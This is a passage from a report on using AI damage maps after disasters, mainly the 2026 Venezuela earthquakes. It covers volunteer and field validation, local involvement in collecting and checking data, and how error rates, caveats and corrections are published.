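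A volunteer check is also limited to places that already have a damage map. In the forum thread, Vittorio Adesso, an independent volunteer, asked which towns and villages had none. Adesso used a script to test whether the centre point of each populated place in OpenStreetMap lay inside the area covered by Microsoft's damage map, the Copernicus damage maps, or a HOT mapping project around La Guaira.

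Of 109 places along the La Guaira coast, 42 lay outside all three. Most of these were on the coast road east of Caraballeda and in the mountain villages of Galipán. Adesso found four more unassessed places further west, on the coast of Carabobo and Falcón states, including Tucacas, where the press had reported that a five-storey building had collapsed.

Adesso acknowledged several weaknesses in this analysis. One of the three areas was only a rough substitute for a damage map, because it showed where HOT's volunteers were tracing buildings, not where anyone had assessed them. A town's centre point can lie inside a map while half the town lies outside it, and OpenStreetMap's list of places is incomplete. The results for the western coast depended on Copernicus alone. A place without a damage map may also have received help, as Tucacas did from international rescue teams.

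Some of these weaknesses make the gap look too small, but Adesso also did not test fAIr's damage layer, and that omission makes the gap look too large. HOT's dataset included Naiguatá from its first release, although the analysis counts that stretch of coast as unassessed. The 42 communities are therefore best treated as places to look into, not as places that every mapping team had overlooked.

Adesso repeated the test after new satellite images arrived, using 25 scenes taken between 25 and 28 June. The scenes covered 29 of the 46 places but missed 17, including Tucacas. Coverage only meant that someone could now assess the damage. Adesso pointed out that MapSwipe could not help with the remaining places until there was a damage map for volunteers to check.

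The case for checking the western coast has since weakened. Adesso had singled it out partly because it was close to the reported epicentre of the larger earthquake. The US Geological Survey first placed that epicentre inland near Yumare and Morón but later revised it to about 20 kilometres west of Catia La Mar, according to DisasterAWARE. The reported collapses are still a reason to check. ACAPS also warned that damage in Carabobo, Falcón, Miranda and Yaracuy might be going unreported because little information was coming out of those states. It is easy to assume that a town with no damage map or news coverage was undamaged.

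### Blocked roads

Another group of volunteers searched for obstacles to aid convoys, such as blocked roads and damage to bridges, airports and ports. They worked with the Planetary Response Network, led by the physicist Brooke Simmons, which runs disaster projects on Zooniverse, a website where the public helps to classify research data. The network had received a request for data on aid access routes, according to Lancaster University's *Appeal for citizen scientists after Venezuela earthquakes*. The Logistics Cluster, a group of aid organisations headed by the World Food Programme, was planning those routes, according to Zooniverse.

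The project opened on 26 June with images from the satellite company Planet (Planetary Response Network, *Venezuela Earthquake 2026*, 2026). Volunteers finished all 637 images in the road and bridge task. An image normally needs 15 answers before it leaves the queue, a number called the retirement limit (Planetary Response Network, *Venezuela Earthquake 2026 Statistics*, 2026). At that limit, the task took about 9,555 answers.

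None of the project's descriptions mention a model choosing which images to show. If none did, volunteers could find a blocked road that no software had noticed, which the MapSwipe volunteers could not do for buildings. This approach requires people to search every image, which was practical here because there were only 637.

Even with a perfect reading of those images, route planners also needed reports from drivers or local officials, because a bridge that the authorities have closed for safety can look usable from above. ACAPS lists the Pan-American Highway, the road from Catia to La Guaira and two bridges among the routes affected by damage or precautionary closures.

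### Field validation

HOT planned a field stage after the volunteer check. Its results page has a section for the field-validation workflow but no field results and no comparison of the volunteers' verdicts with inspections, so the accuracy of the accepted hexagons is unknown.

Early remote estimates were likely to change. The UN's debris estimate, for example, rose from 1.2 million to 2.1 million tonnes by mid-July as sharper images and field validation became available, according to UNDP's *The power of data*.

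A small survey would have been enough for a comparison in La Guaira. Inspectors could have visited a random sample of accepted, uncertain and unflagged hexagons and recorded whether each contained a damaged building. The accepted hexagons would have shown how often the crowd was right, and the uncertain ones how much real damage the voting rule had left unconfirmed. The unflagged hexagons would have provided the missing evidence on recall.

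### HOT's lessons and a better design

In its slides, HOT is more cautious than the people who publicised its work. It concludes that AI damage maps are usable in a disaster if people validate them at scale, and that organisations should publish them only with caveats. It found decisions easy where most volunteers agreed and hard where the votes conflicted. It also acknowledges that many people can make the same mistake, and that remote validation is incomplete without field data.

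The warning about shared mistakes applies even to hexagons on which all the volunteers agreed, since an unfinished upper floor could mislead every one of them. HOT could have reduced the risk by asking Venezuelans who knew the local building types to prepare the volunteers' examples and recheck a sample of the accepted hexagons.

The simplest improvement would have been a third answer, with separate buttons for "no visible damage" and "can't tell". HOT could then have taken false alarms off the map, ordered new images for the clouded hexagons and sent split votes to an analyst. Under the existing rule, an analyst reviewing a split vote would first have to work out whether the volunteers had disagreed about a roof or couldn't see it.

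HOT could also have added unflagged hexagons to the queue with little extra work. Collecting five votes on each of 600 randomly chosen unflagged hexagons that contained buildings would have required 3,000 votes, or five from each of the 600 volunteers. HOT could then have estimated how much visible damage its models had missed in the towns they covered.

Caracas needed a different approach. Street-level photographs can show leaning columns and crushed ground floors, so volunteers could have checked these instead of satellite images, provided that people in the city were able to take and send them. HOT could have used its map of building density and reports from residents to suggest where to start. fAIr's flags would still have helped to find roofs that had visibly collapsed, but a lack of flags should not have been a reason to leave a street unphotographed.

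## Adding local knowledge and field checks

People in an affected area can take street-level photographs and tell a mapping team whether a clinic is open and whether its wall was already missing last year. But collecting this information takes time and can put people in danger, and local answers can be wrong.

### What local people know

A damaged building may still be in use. In January 2023, local data collectors in Haiti returned to 30 timber-framed houses that had performed well in the earthquake of August 2021. Kijewski-Correa, Canales and colleagues (2024), in *A hybrid model for post-earthquake performance assessments in challenging contexts*, report that 21 of the houses had some damage, mostly to the stone filling between the posts, but were habitable under tarpaulins. A map that marked all 21 as damaged would be correct, but it would be a poor guide to which families had no home.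 A map could also mark a clinic as undamaged because its roof is sound, even if the clinic has no staff, water or power.

Local construction affects how serious damage is. In Haiti, masonry walls carry the roof, so deep cracks in them count as severe damage. In timber-framed houses there, the posts carry the roof, so a house that has lost the filling from a few wall panels may be only moderately damaged.

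Some apparent damage is older than the disaster. *Lessons for Remote Post-earthquake Reconnaissance from the 14 August 2021 Haiti Earthquake* (Whitworth, Giardina and colleagues, 2022) describes how British-led engineers studied photographs of Haitian houses with tarpaulins for walls. They often couldn't tell whether the tarpaulins were repairs or had been there before the earthquake. The problem is probably worst in informal settlements, where makeshift materials are normal. A neighbour can usually resolve it quickly by describing the house as it was before.

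An opinion piece in Devex, a news site about aid, gives two examples from the UN Development Programme's rapid assessments. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, models located roads blocked by rubble, but local volunteers knew which of them led to the school, the clinics and the market. After floods in Colombia in late 2024, assessors from the Wayuu indigenous group went door to door with community leaders. One of them said that people spoke openly because the assessors were from their own community. The article promotes this way of working, so its examples are useful as anecdotes but don't test how well it works.

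Place names matter when a team uses reports from the ground. Turkey's environment ministry published its 2023 building inspections by address, according to *The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes* (Voelker, Milillo and colleagues, 2024). Before a team can use such an inspection to correct a damage map, somebody has to match the address to a building outline, and a resident may know a street by a name that isn't on the base map.

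### The field survey after Typhoon Haiyan

After Typhoon Haiyan struck the central Philippines in November 2013, the American Red Cross asked HOT's volunteers to mark damaged buildings in OpenStreetMap from satellite images, with no damage model involved. It then worked with REACH, a humanitarian research initiative, to check the volunteers' tags against the buildings themselves. IMPACT Initiatives' *Groundtruthing Open Street Map Building Damage Assessment* (2014) describes the results.

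The researchers chose five municipalities where volunteers had tagged many buildings. They added a sixth, Carles, which the volunteers assessed only at their request. Within built-up areas, the researchers picked random points and printed a map of the buildings around each one. Locally hired university students assessed the 1,340 buildings on these maps. The maps showed every building as a plain rectangle with an identification number, so the volunteers' tags could not influence the students.

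| Grade | Volunteers' tags | Field survey |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 33% | 14% |
| Major damage | 29% | 39% |
| Partial or no damage | 38% | 47% |

Agreement on individual buildings was even worse than these totals suggest. Only 36 percent of buildings had the right grade. Of those tagged as destroyed, 16 percent were in fact destroyed, hardly more than the 14 percent of all buildings surveyed. Of those tagged as undamaged, half had major damage or were destroyed, compared with 53 percent of all buildings.

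Two unrelated sets of labels with the totals in the table would agree on about 34 percent of buildings, so Cohen's kappa is close to zero:

(0.36 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.03

The tags were almost no help in identifying individual damaged buildings. IMPACT Initiatives mainly blames the images, in which each pixel covered about a square metre. The researchers re-examined a small sample of buildings that volunteers had tagged as undamaged but students had found badly damaged. Most looked intact in the image. The researchers attributed 20 percent of the tags they reviewed to mistakes by the volunteers.

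The design of the comparison probably made the volunteers look somewhat less accurate than they were. They had tagged the buildings 7 to 10 days after the typhoon, while the students started on day 20, when some families could already have made repairs. The students also followed a guide that treated a missing roof as major damage on a wooden house but as minor damage on a concrete one. The researchers then grouped minor damage with "no damage". If a volunteer correctly noticed that a concrete house had lost its roof, the comparison would probably have counted that tag as an error.

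Tacloban City accounted for nearly all the excess of "destroyed" tags. The researchers suggest a "media effect", in which volunteers who had seen the city on the news expected to find destruction there. Many badly damaged roofs could also produce this pattern, because a house with such a roof can look destroyed at this pixel size. In Carles, which had little publicity, the volunteers never overestimated the damage, though even there only 39 percent of the tags were right. They had also checked the pre-disaster buildings in Carles thoroughly, so the survey can't separate the effect of low publicity from that of the checking.

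When the American Red Cross announced the *Interim Report* of this study on HOT's mailing list in February 2014, one subscriber objected that its summary and conclusion did not reflect the problems with the imagery. The final version, published that April, begins its conclusion with those problems.

### Later comparisons in Turkey and Haiti

Remote readings still find less damage than inspectors do, even though satellite images have become sharper since 2013. After the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, the Netherlands Red Cross's automated assessment of February images identified 59 percent of the damage that the environment ministry found on site, according to *Complementarity of field and remote sensing based damage assessments*. People examining April images identified 24 percent more damage than the automated assessment, which would be about 73 percent of the ministry's total (0.59 × 1.24).

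These percentages appear to compare totals, so they may not measure recall. If some of the automated flags were false alarms, the assessment found less than 59 percent of the truly damaged buildings. Crews may also have demolished some buildings before the April images were taken, and a demolished building would be easier to notice than the original damage.

Field and image assessments showed similar gaps after earlier earthquakes. IMPACT Initiatives cites a British study of the 2010 Haiti earthquake in which kappa between field and satellite grades was 0.22, compared with 0.31 for sharper aerial images. It also cites a study of the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, where a network of scientists reading images had an accuracy of 36 percent and missed 64 percent of the damaged buildings. The 36 percent is probably the share of damaged buildings that the scientists found, since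 the two figures add up to 100, and its match with the Haiyan figure is a coincidence.

A ground survey can find a higher damage rate than a satellite map because of where the surveyors went, even if the map missed nothing. *A Bayesian Approach for Earthquake Impact Modelling* (2024) notes a stark difference between the damage rates in ground and satellite data from Haiti in 2021. The satellite maps may have underreported damage, or the surveyors may have gone to badly hit places. The second explanation has some support, because Kijewski-Correa and colleagues, who collected the ground data, gave priority to towns with more reported damage.

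Inspections can also contain errors. Taşkın, Musaoğlu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Earthquake Damage Mapping via Remote Sensing*, warn that field labels vary between regions and include human mistakes. The Turkish ministry's data had suspiciously few "moderately damaged" buildings, and Voelker and colleagues left that class out of their analysis. The ministry also changed the grades of some buildings over the following month, presumably after residents objected and inspectors looked again. A team that compares its map with official inspections should therefore note the date of the inspection data it used.

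### The hybrid model in Haiti

Foreign engineers could not safely survey buildings after the 2021 Haiti earthquake. Someone had assassinated the president a few weeks earlier, and security was getting worse. Kijewski-Correa and colleagues therefore divided the work. People on site collected the evidence, and engineers in other countries assessed it. The collectors started six days after the earthquake and continued for ten weeks:

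1. Each morning, coordinators used WhatsApp to send the collectors a map with a route to follow or a zone to cover.
2. Teams of two to five people travelled by motorbike and recorded every third building they passed. They also recorded every school, clinic and government building, and every standard house built by an aid organisation.
3. In a phone app in Creole and English, the collector marked the building's position, recorded its use, and photographed it from every side they could reach. They added close-ups of the damage and spoken notes, including what bystanders knew about the building's age and builder.
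4. A translator wrote an English version of the recordings.
5. An engineer, one of about 200 volunteers, identified the type of construction, chose one of five damage grades and rated the quality of the record.

The collectors had no technical background but came from the regions they surveyed. The rule to photograph every third building made it harder for them to choose only the most dramatic ruins. Most of the engineers did not know Haitian construction, so the coordinators gave them an illustrated guide to it. A field officer from GeoHazards International, one of the partners, lived near the epicentre and ran training and logistics.

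The project produced 12,536 usable records, including 927 schools and 102 medical facilities. Up to 40 collectors worked each day, and they reached places the government's teams could not, because those teams kept to the main and secondary roads.

Nobody has shown how accurate the grades were. Kijewski-Correa and colleagues conclude that hybrid surveys can match the quality of traditional ones, but they did not send engineers to regrade a sample of the buildings in person. They cite research on the 2010 earthquake in which trained non-experts assessed damage in images at least as well as engineers. That research makes their conclusion plausible, but it did not test the full process from collector to translator to engineer.

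Whitworth and colleagues, who graded 2,062 of the buildings, found the photographs essential for identifying cracks and other lighter damage, but complained that some were taken at awkward angles or left out important parts of the structure. Kijewski-Correa also co-wrote that account, so it is a frank report by participants, not an outside evaluation.

The method was also slow. The engineers were still grading in early 2022, long after the first relief decisions. A team that needs answers within days would have to limit the method to a few hundred buildings.

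The local photographs also improved a model. Kijewski-Correa and colleagues trained software to find houses with a particular kind of timber bracing, starting with aid organisations' publicity photographs, which showed finished, brightly painted houses from the front. The software was right about only 66 percent of the images Haitian collectors took. After more training on 61 of the collectors' images, its accuracy rose to 87 percent. The researchers had used the same 61 images for the first test and do not name a new test set, so the real gain may be smaller.

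### Consultation and authority

The Haitian collectors supplied nearly all the evidence, but coordinators chose their routes and engineers abroad decided the grades. Whitworth and colleagues point out that calling such a mission "remote" gives the credit to the engineers and hides the work of the people on site.

Nesta's *Localising AI for crisis response* (2022) describes two Red Cross projects that tried to give local people more influence over AI tools. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, worked with the Nepal Red Cross on a model that predicts which household items families need after a flood, and with the Cameroon Red Cross on a tool for answering rumours about COVID-19. Neither tool makes damage maps, but both projects show how much local people can change such tools.

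| Role | Example | What local people influenced | What they did not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing training examples | HOT trained students and residents in Freetown to use fAIr | The buildings from which the model learns, and whether a model is good enough to publish | How aid organisations use the finished map |
| Reviewing outputs | Red Cross staff in Cameroon wrote new rumours to test the tool | They exposed a blind spot in the model | Whether the developers fixed it |
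| Collecting field data | Residents in Haiti photographed buildings | The evidence for each grade | The route and the grade |
| Setting priorities | The Nepal Red Cross chose a problem that communities had complained about for years | What the tool was for, and the removal of ethnicity from its inputs | Use and oversight after the prototype, which the project did not cover |
| Rejecting a tool | Red Cross staff in Mustang, Nepal, would use the model only if it learned from data from their own district | The conditions they stated | Whether anyone had to meet them |

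The Mustang staff came closest to vetoing a model. They rated it above their existing process but refused to rely on it because its data came from two other districts. Their objection was sound, since a model can be less accurate outside the area its data came from, a problem known as domain shift. But Nesta's project ended with a prototype, so nobody had to decide whether the staff could stop its use.

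The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* argues that local data collection and validation workshops are not enough if outsiders still choose the model, decide how much risk is acceptable and control procurement. In *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, Vinck and Pham (2026) draw on the history of KoboToolbox, the data-collection tool they founded, and ask who can say no to AI used in the name of people in crisis.

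Before a disaster, the mapping organisation can agree in writing that a named local body may withhold the damage map for its own area, and that the organisation will comply unless it can answer the objection. If local reviewers can only send comments to a manager who may ignore them, the organisation is consulting them. This can still improve the map, but the organisation shouldn't present it as local control.

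A veto can also do harm. A delayed map may leave rescuers without information, and the mayor who holds the veto may not represent people in an informal settlement at the edge of town. Local reviewers also don't always set a stricter standard. Nesta found that participants were willing to use the tools beyond their intended purpose as long as the tools were "good enough". Local decision-makers therefore need a deadline for deciding and, like a foreign agency, the map's estimated error rates.

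### Safety, pay and reliability

Kijewski-Correa and colleagues list lower risk as a benefit of hybrid surveys. Foreign engineers faced less risk, but the Haitian collectors still faced unrest, fuel shortages and blocked roads. A project should let collectors refuse a route without losing pay, and stop work when aftershocks or violence make an area dangerous. Collectors should also stay outside damaged buildings. The second Haitian app allowed indoor questions only if the collector judged the house safe and the owner agreed, but someone without engineering training may not recognise a weakened column.

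Many local people have lost relatives or homes. Whitworth and colleagues could hear the trauma in the audio recordings from Haiti. Coordinators can recruit from a less affected town nearby, though those recruits will lack some local knowledge. They should not ask anyone to survey their own street. Residents who want to help can choose a lighter task, such as identifying building types from old photographs.

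Published accounts are often vague about pay. Whitworth and colleagues call the Haitian collectors volunteers, while Kijewski-Correa and colleagues name the project's funders but don't state the collectors' wages. People who work all day in place of an organisation's own staff deserve a daily wage, plus fuel, phone data and insurance. Paying them for each damaged building would be a mistake because it would reward them for finding damage.

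Poor connections are easier to deal with. The Haitian app uploaded records whenever a connection was available, and the students in the Philippines carried printed maps. Collectors who are offline can't see which buildings their colleagues have already recorded, so each team needs its own zone.

A local reviewer may know one district well and the next one hardly at all. This was also a concern in the Ghana road experiment, where each student covered a very large area. Pairing a local reviewer with a remote one helps, because the local reviewer knows the buildings and the remote one has seen what similar damage looks like in many towns. They should each assess a building separately before they discuss it.

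People may also have a stake in the result. A family might exaggerate damage to qualify for aid, while a landlord might hide cracks to avoid a demolition order. Teams should check their answers but still include them, since contractors and officials have interests too. In Haiti, the person who took the photographs did not choose the grade, which made it harder for one person to change the result. A project can also have a second collector from another neighbourhood revisit perhaps one building in ten. If a resident objects to a grade, the team should review the evidence and keep both answers on record.

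Most of these arrangements are hard to make in the first week after a disaster. Whitworth and colleagues had no existing contacts in Haiti and struggled to find people with the right local knowledge. IMPACT Initiatives recommends preparing guides to local construction for mappers. A local partner could make one before a disaster from photographs of ordinary undamaged houses, including unfinished and patched-up ones that look damaged from above.

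### A field-check procedure

A team choosing sites for field checks needs two separate lists. One contains buildings whose damage rating has to be settled, such as hospitals and buildings on which reviewers disagree. The other is a random sample for measuring the map's errors. HOT's Venezuelan project had no such sample. Voelker and colleagues looked for districts with a mixture of damaged and intact buildings. This is a good way to study how different buildings fail, but it would not work for the second list, because the map's error rate may be higher in those districts than elsewhere.

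The sample should include unflagged buildings too, and the team has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose a map has 8,000 flagged and 60,000 unflagged buildings, and collectors find damage in 150 of 200 flagged buildings and 20 of 400 unflagged ones. Scaled up to the whole map, that makes 6,000 flagged and 3,000 unflagged damaged buildings, so recall is about 67 percent. Counting the damaged buildings that collectors visited without weighting them would give 150 out of 170, or 88 percent, which is far too high.

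Visiting buildings in groups saves travel, but neighbouring buildings tend to have similar damage, so each extra one adds less information. A common formula for the effective sample size is:

effective sample = buildings visited ÷ (1 + (buildings per group − 1) × similarity)

Similarity runs from 0, if neighbours are no more alike than distant buildings, to 1, if they are identical. With a similarity of 0.2, 300 buildings in groups of ten give about as much information as 107 buildings chosen separately, and 300 in groups of three give about as much as 214. The Haitian project averaged around 180 records a day, so a similar team could visit 600 buildings in three or four days if travel were no harder.

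**Asking the questions.** The collector's map should show the building's outline and number but not the model's answer, as in the Philippines. A short form is enough:

- Is this the building on the map, and does the outline cover only this building?
- What was it used for before the disaster, and is it in use now?
- What damage is visible from each side? (with photographs)
- Was any of this damage there before?
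- Has anyone repaired or cleared anything since the disaster?
- Which parts could the collector not see?

The collector also records the date and whether each answer comes from their own observation or from a resident. Details about who lives in the building belong in a protected file, not on OpenStreetMap. A collector who is not an engineer can use the form to establish that a building is damaged, but not to certify that it is safe.

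Each record needs separate columns for the model's output, the remote reviewer's judgment and the field finding. If the field finding overwrites the other two, nobody can later calculate how often the model was wrong. When the three differ, someone should compare the field photographs with the satellite image and record the reason.

**Returning the answer to the map.** The right correction depends on that reason:

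| Reason for the disagreement | Correction |
|---|---|
| The outline is wrong or covers several buildings | Correct the base map, then score the building again |
| An intact building looks damaged from above | Remove the flag and look for similar buildings elsewhere |
| The damage is visible in the image, but the model missed it | Add the damage and use the building as a training example |
| The damage is not visible in the image | Add the damage, marked as a field finding, but do not train the image model on it |
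| The damage is older than the disaster | Record it separately from disaster damage |
| Someone has repaired or cleared the building since | Keep the original damage and add the current condition with its date |
| The collector could not reach or see the building | Leave its field result as unknown |

Hidden damage is better left out of the training data. If the team labels a building with a sound roof and a crushed ground floor as damaged, the model can only learn from the roof, and may start flagging intact houses with similar roofs. The team can better use those cases to estimate how much damage the map will miss however well the model performs, and to decide which neighbourhoods engineers need to check on foot.

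## Publishing the map, correcting it and assigning responsibility

A team that has sampled its map and checked some of it in the field knows far more about the errors than the people who will use the map. Those users may see only a PDF or a number in a news report. How they can safely use the map or the number depends on the information attached to it and on whether a correction can reach them.

### What to publish with the map

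In a short warning on *Satellite-detected damage in Île de Mozambique as of 18 March 2025* (2025), UNOSAT called the analysis preliminary and not yet validated in the field, and asked readers for feedback from the ground. The warning discourages overconfidence, but a planner can't tell from it whether the map missed a tenth of the damage or half.

Microsoft's first map of Toamasina, the Madagascan port that Cyclone Gezani hit in February 2026, can illustrate what a fuller note would contain. The middle column draws on the account by Robinson and colleagues.

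| Item | Entry for Toamasina | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Airbus, 15 February 2026 | Users take old damage for current damage |
| Area | 90 square kilometres | A suburb outside the image looks undamaged |
| Buildings counted | Those larger than 50 square metres | Small homes disappear from the total |
| Buildings nobody could assess | No figure given | Clouded streets count as intact |
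| Error rates and reference | 97% recall and 79% precision, against a reading of the imagery | Users treat every flag as a damaged house |
| Review | Someone labelled a sample of buildings from the imagery | Users assume that people checked every building |
| Unsuitable uses | Replacing field validation | An office refuses aid because a house has no flag |

Most of these entries come from a technical report, which few users of the map will read. A library's copy of the catalogue record, Microsoft AI for Good Lab's *Cyclone Gezanine (Toamasina, Madagascar)* (2026), gives the image source, date, place and licence but no error rates. The original record may contain more, but anyone who finds the map through the library won't see it. The copy also gives an issue date of 23 March, 36 days after the satellite took the image, so a user could easily think the map shows the city in late March. UNOSAT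 usually puts the date in the title, which helps to prevent this mistake.

A version number and date also help, because someone who opens a report weeks later will know to look for a newer one. *Phase 1 Response to M7.2 & M7.5 Venezuela Earthquakes, June 24, 2026* (Chen, Espinoza Otalora and colleagues, 2026) states at the front that it is version 1.0, last updated on 29 June, and that it used public data from the first 48 hours with little checking on the ground.

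Some of this information belongs in the data itself, because people copy rows from one file to another and leave the notes behind. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) includes it in its file of volunteer verdicts from Venezuela, which records the votes for each hexagon, the model that flagged it and a link to the image the volunteers saw, so that a user who doubts a verdict can look at the same image.

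### "No damage found" and "not assessed"

These two results can become confused through ordinary data handling. An analyst exports only the damaged buildings to keep the file small. A planner counts them by district, the spreadsheet fills the empty districts with zeros, and the mapping software colours the zeros green. Here is how that could look for three invented districts with 10,000 buildings each:

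| District | Visible buildings | Flagged | Share of all buildings | Share of visible buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 5% |
| Centre | 2,000 | 400 | 4% | 20% |
| South | 0 | 0 | 0% | unknown |

Centre has the highest known damage rate, and nobody has looked at South. A planner with only the flags would send teams to North first and send none to South.

Counting buildings hidden by cloud as intact lowers the damage rate, and the error grows with the share of buildings hidden. On Microsoft's map of the Venezuelan coast, cloud hid 3,000 of about 72,000 buildings. The lab flagged 8,400 as damaged, which is about 12 percent with or without the hidden buildings in the total. In Black River, Jamaica, cloud hid more than half of the buildings, so counting them as intact would more than halve the damage rate.

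The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's status table for its Venezuelan dataset clearly distinguishes areas that were not assessed from those where no damage was detected. For Caracas, the team entered "no" under Microsoft, whose map did not cover the city, and "assessed, none detected" under the radar map. It also published the outline of each assessed area as a separate file, so users can check whether a village lies inside it. But "none detected" did not mean that Caracas was undamaged. A damage file therefore needs at least four values: damage visible, no damage visible, could not assess, and outside the assessed area. "Undamaged" is best kept for buildings that someone has inspected.

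### Labels that mislead

"Human validated" can mean that an analyst checked 250 buildings, that volunteers voted on the flagged areas, or that an inspector visited every house. In the "Human validated?" column of HOT's status table, the entry is just "Yes" for La Guaira, where volunteers had voted on flagged hexagons.

A label should state who looked, what they looked at, and which answers they could give. For La Guaira, it might read, "Volunteers looked at satellite images of areas that a model had flagged, and most of them saw damage here. They did not check unflagged areas."

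UN-SPIDER describes more careful wording for a possibly damaged building in La Lucha, Venezuela. Analysts found an unusual signal there in an image that records many narrow bands of colour, and ordinary satellite images from before and after the earthquakes also pointed to an affected building. The case was still published as a "verification case" rather than a confirmed finding, so users could see that it needed further checking.

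Even accurate wording can be misreported. Two days after the earthquakes, UNDP (2026) wrote that 1.7 million structures "were in affected areas". Health Policy Watch's *Hopes Fade for Survivors of Venezuela Earthquakes* reported this as an estimate that 1.7 million structures had been damaged, about 29 times the NASA-based figure of 58,000. UNDP could have made the mistake less likely by adding that it had not yet estimated how many of the structures were damaged.

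UNDP also repeated its own damage estimate without the original context. It first estimated direct physical damage at $6.7 billion, with a range of $4.7 billion to $8.7 billion, and explained that this left out infrastructure and long-term reconstruction. Its later web page, *Venezuela is rebuilding*, gives the figure as "USD 6.7B", with no range or date beside it. By 6 July, UN News' *Venezuela quake* (2026) was reporting a damage estimate of $37 billion. The two figures probably measure different things, but a visitor to UNDP's page could not tell that the smaller one dates from the first two days.

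### UNDP's debris estimate in Venezuela

On 29 June 2026, five days after the earthquakes, UNDP (2026) gave a preliminary estimate of 1.2 million tonnes of debris in the hardest-hit areas of La Guaira state. Its rapid assessment tool, RAPIDA, combined AI damage maps with building outlines, building heights and local engineering knowledge. On 17 July, a Venezuelan minister presented a new estimate of 2.1 million tonnes, which the government and UNDP had based on drone and helicopter flights and field measurements, according to El Comercio's *Los terremotos en Venezuela han dejado más de dos millones de toneladas*.

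| Debris | 29 June | 17 July | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building material | 915,000 tonnes | 1,529,000 tonnes | 67% |
| Household and personal goods | 332,000 tonnes | 577,000 tonnes | 74% |
| Total | 1,247,000 tonnes | 2,106,000 tonnes | 69% |

In August, UNDP attributed the increase to sharper images and field validation. But in its 24 July release, UNDP (2026) had also said that the new estimate included the Capital District, which the first one left out. Neither account breaks the total down by area, so it's impossible to tell how far off the first estimate was for La Guaira.

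The source of the increase matters to anyone who used the first figure. If the whole increase came from the Capital District, a plan for La Guaira based on that figure would have been sound, but a planner who took 1.2 million tonnes as the national total would have arranged nothing for the capital. If it all came from better data, the same plan would have covered only 59 percent of the debris in La Guaira.

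UNDP meant the estimate for planning debris removal, transport, storage and disposal, which all depend on the total. The first figure amounts to about 62,000 loads for 20-tonne trucks, and the second to about 105,000. At 800 loads a day, hauling would take 78 days for the first and 132 for the second. The minister listed 11 temporary disposal sites in La Guaira. If all the debris went to those sites, each would need room for an average of 113,000 tonnes under the first figure and 191,000 under the second.

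Decisions about where to start in La Guaira would probably have held up better. The first estimate put the largest volumes in Catia La Mar, Caraballeda and Urimare, and UNDP's later accounts don't contradict that. But the estimate had no figure for Caracas, so it could not help anyone choose between La Guaira and Caracas.

UNDP gave no range with its first debris figure. Its range for the financial damage was about 30 percent either way, and the same margin on the debris would have reached only 1.6 million tonnes. Such a range covers uncertainty about the places in the estimate but not the places left out, so planners also need to know which area the estimate covers. A government can reasonably use an early figure like this to start hauling debris and open its first sites, provided its contracts allow the volume to grow. It should wait for field data before fixing the size of a permanent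 landfill.

### Why the two maps of Toamasina can't be subtracted

Microsoft's lab mapped Toamasina twice, six weeks apart. The share of buildings mapped as damaged fell from 55 to 43 percent, but this does not necessarily mean that residents had repaired 12 of every 100 buildings.

| | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Airbus, 15 February 2026 | Vantor, 29 March 2026 |
| Area | 90 square kilometres | 40 square kilometres |
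| Damaged buildings over 50 square metres | 23,000 (55%) | 13,000 (43%) |
| Recall | 97% | 83% |
| Precision | 79% | 87% |

The counts can't be subtracted, because the second map covers less than half the area. The percentages have the same problem, since they would fall without any repairs if the second image left out some badly hit districts.

Robinson and colleagues dealt with this by comparing only the buildings that were cloud-free in both images. Even among these, many that counted as damaged in February counted as undamaged in March. But the two maps have different error rates, which can also produce this pattern.

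Suppose 1,000 buildings appear on both maps, 500 of them are damaged, and none are repaired between the two maps. With the error rates in the table, the February map flags 485 damaged buildings and about 129 undamaged ones, 614 in total. The March map flags 415 damaged buildings and about 62 undamaged ones, 477 in total. The difference in error rates alone lowers the flagged share from 61 to 48 percent, slightly more than the published fall.

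If the two maps' errors are unrelated, about 195 of these buildings change from damaged to undamaged and about 58 change from undamaged to damaged. Few houses become storm-damaged weeks after the storm, so a team that sees many changes of the second kind should suspect its maps.

Some roofs in Toamasina may still have been repaired. The lab had probably already adjusted the published percentages using its validation samples, in which case the error rates would explain less of the fall. Robinson and colleagues conclude that separating real change from disagreement between the maps requires precisely aligned images and validated error rates. A team could also draw a random sample of the buildings that changed status and have one person compare both images without seeing how the maps had flagged them. New roofing sheets would suggest a repair, while a different viewing angle would suggest a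 change in what was visible. The team could then visit any buildings that remained unclear.

Official figures are also hard to compare with the maps. ClickOrlando's *Cyclone Gezani leaves 36 dead and thousands of homes destroyed in Madagascar* (2026) reports that Madagascar's president said 75 percent of the city was damaged or destroyed, and that the disaster agency counted 17,980 houses destroyed and more than 37,000 damaged by the cyclone. The agency's count apparently isn't limited to Toamasina. The lab's totals leave out the smallest buildings, which probably include many of the flimsiest homes.

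### Withdrawing a map and correcting old copies

Publishers can take down their own file but can't recall copies of it. Microsoft's licence for the Toamasina map lets anyone republish it with credit. People downloaded OpenStreetMap data for the recent disasters in Madagascar and Mozambique over 440 times from the Humanitarian Data Exchange, an aid data platform, according to an OpenStreetMap diary entry (SColchester, 2026). Any of those copies could have gone into another map or a printed briefing.

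Before release, the publisher should name one person who can withdraw the map at any hour without asking the model's developer. Good reasons for withdrawing it include misaligned outlines, an unsuitable image, an error rate much higher than the published one, and danger to people on the ground. The old web address should then show a notice with the reason and the replacement. An archived copy, marked as withdrawn, lets investigators check decisions against the map people had at the time.

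Other organisations may have built on a map before it is withdrawn. If Microsoft had withdrawn its Venezuelan map, HOT could have used the recorded source of each flag to find every hexagon that depended on that map alone.

The OpenStreetMap data for Gezani was updated weekly, and users can subscribe to notices of updates, according to its catalogue entry (OpenStreetMap contributors, 2026). People with a printout don't get these notices, so every printed map should carry a phone number, a web address and a date after which the reader must check for a new version. If a map contains a dangerous error, such as showing a damaged hospital as intact, the publisher should call the organisations it knows are using the map.

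A correction should also identify what changed. HOT noted in its changelog that it had recalculated its Venezuelan results using newer composites of pre-earthquake images and areas clipped to the land. A team that had planned visits from the first version would also need a list of buildings whose grades had changed.

### How residents can contest an entry

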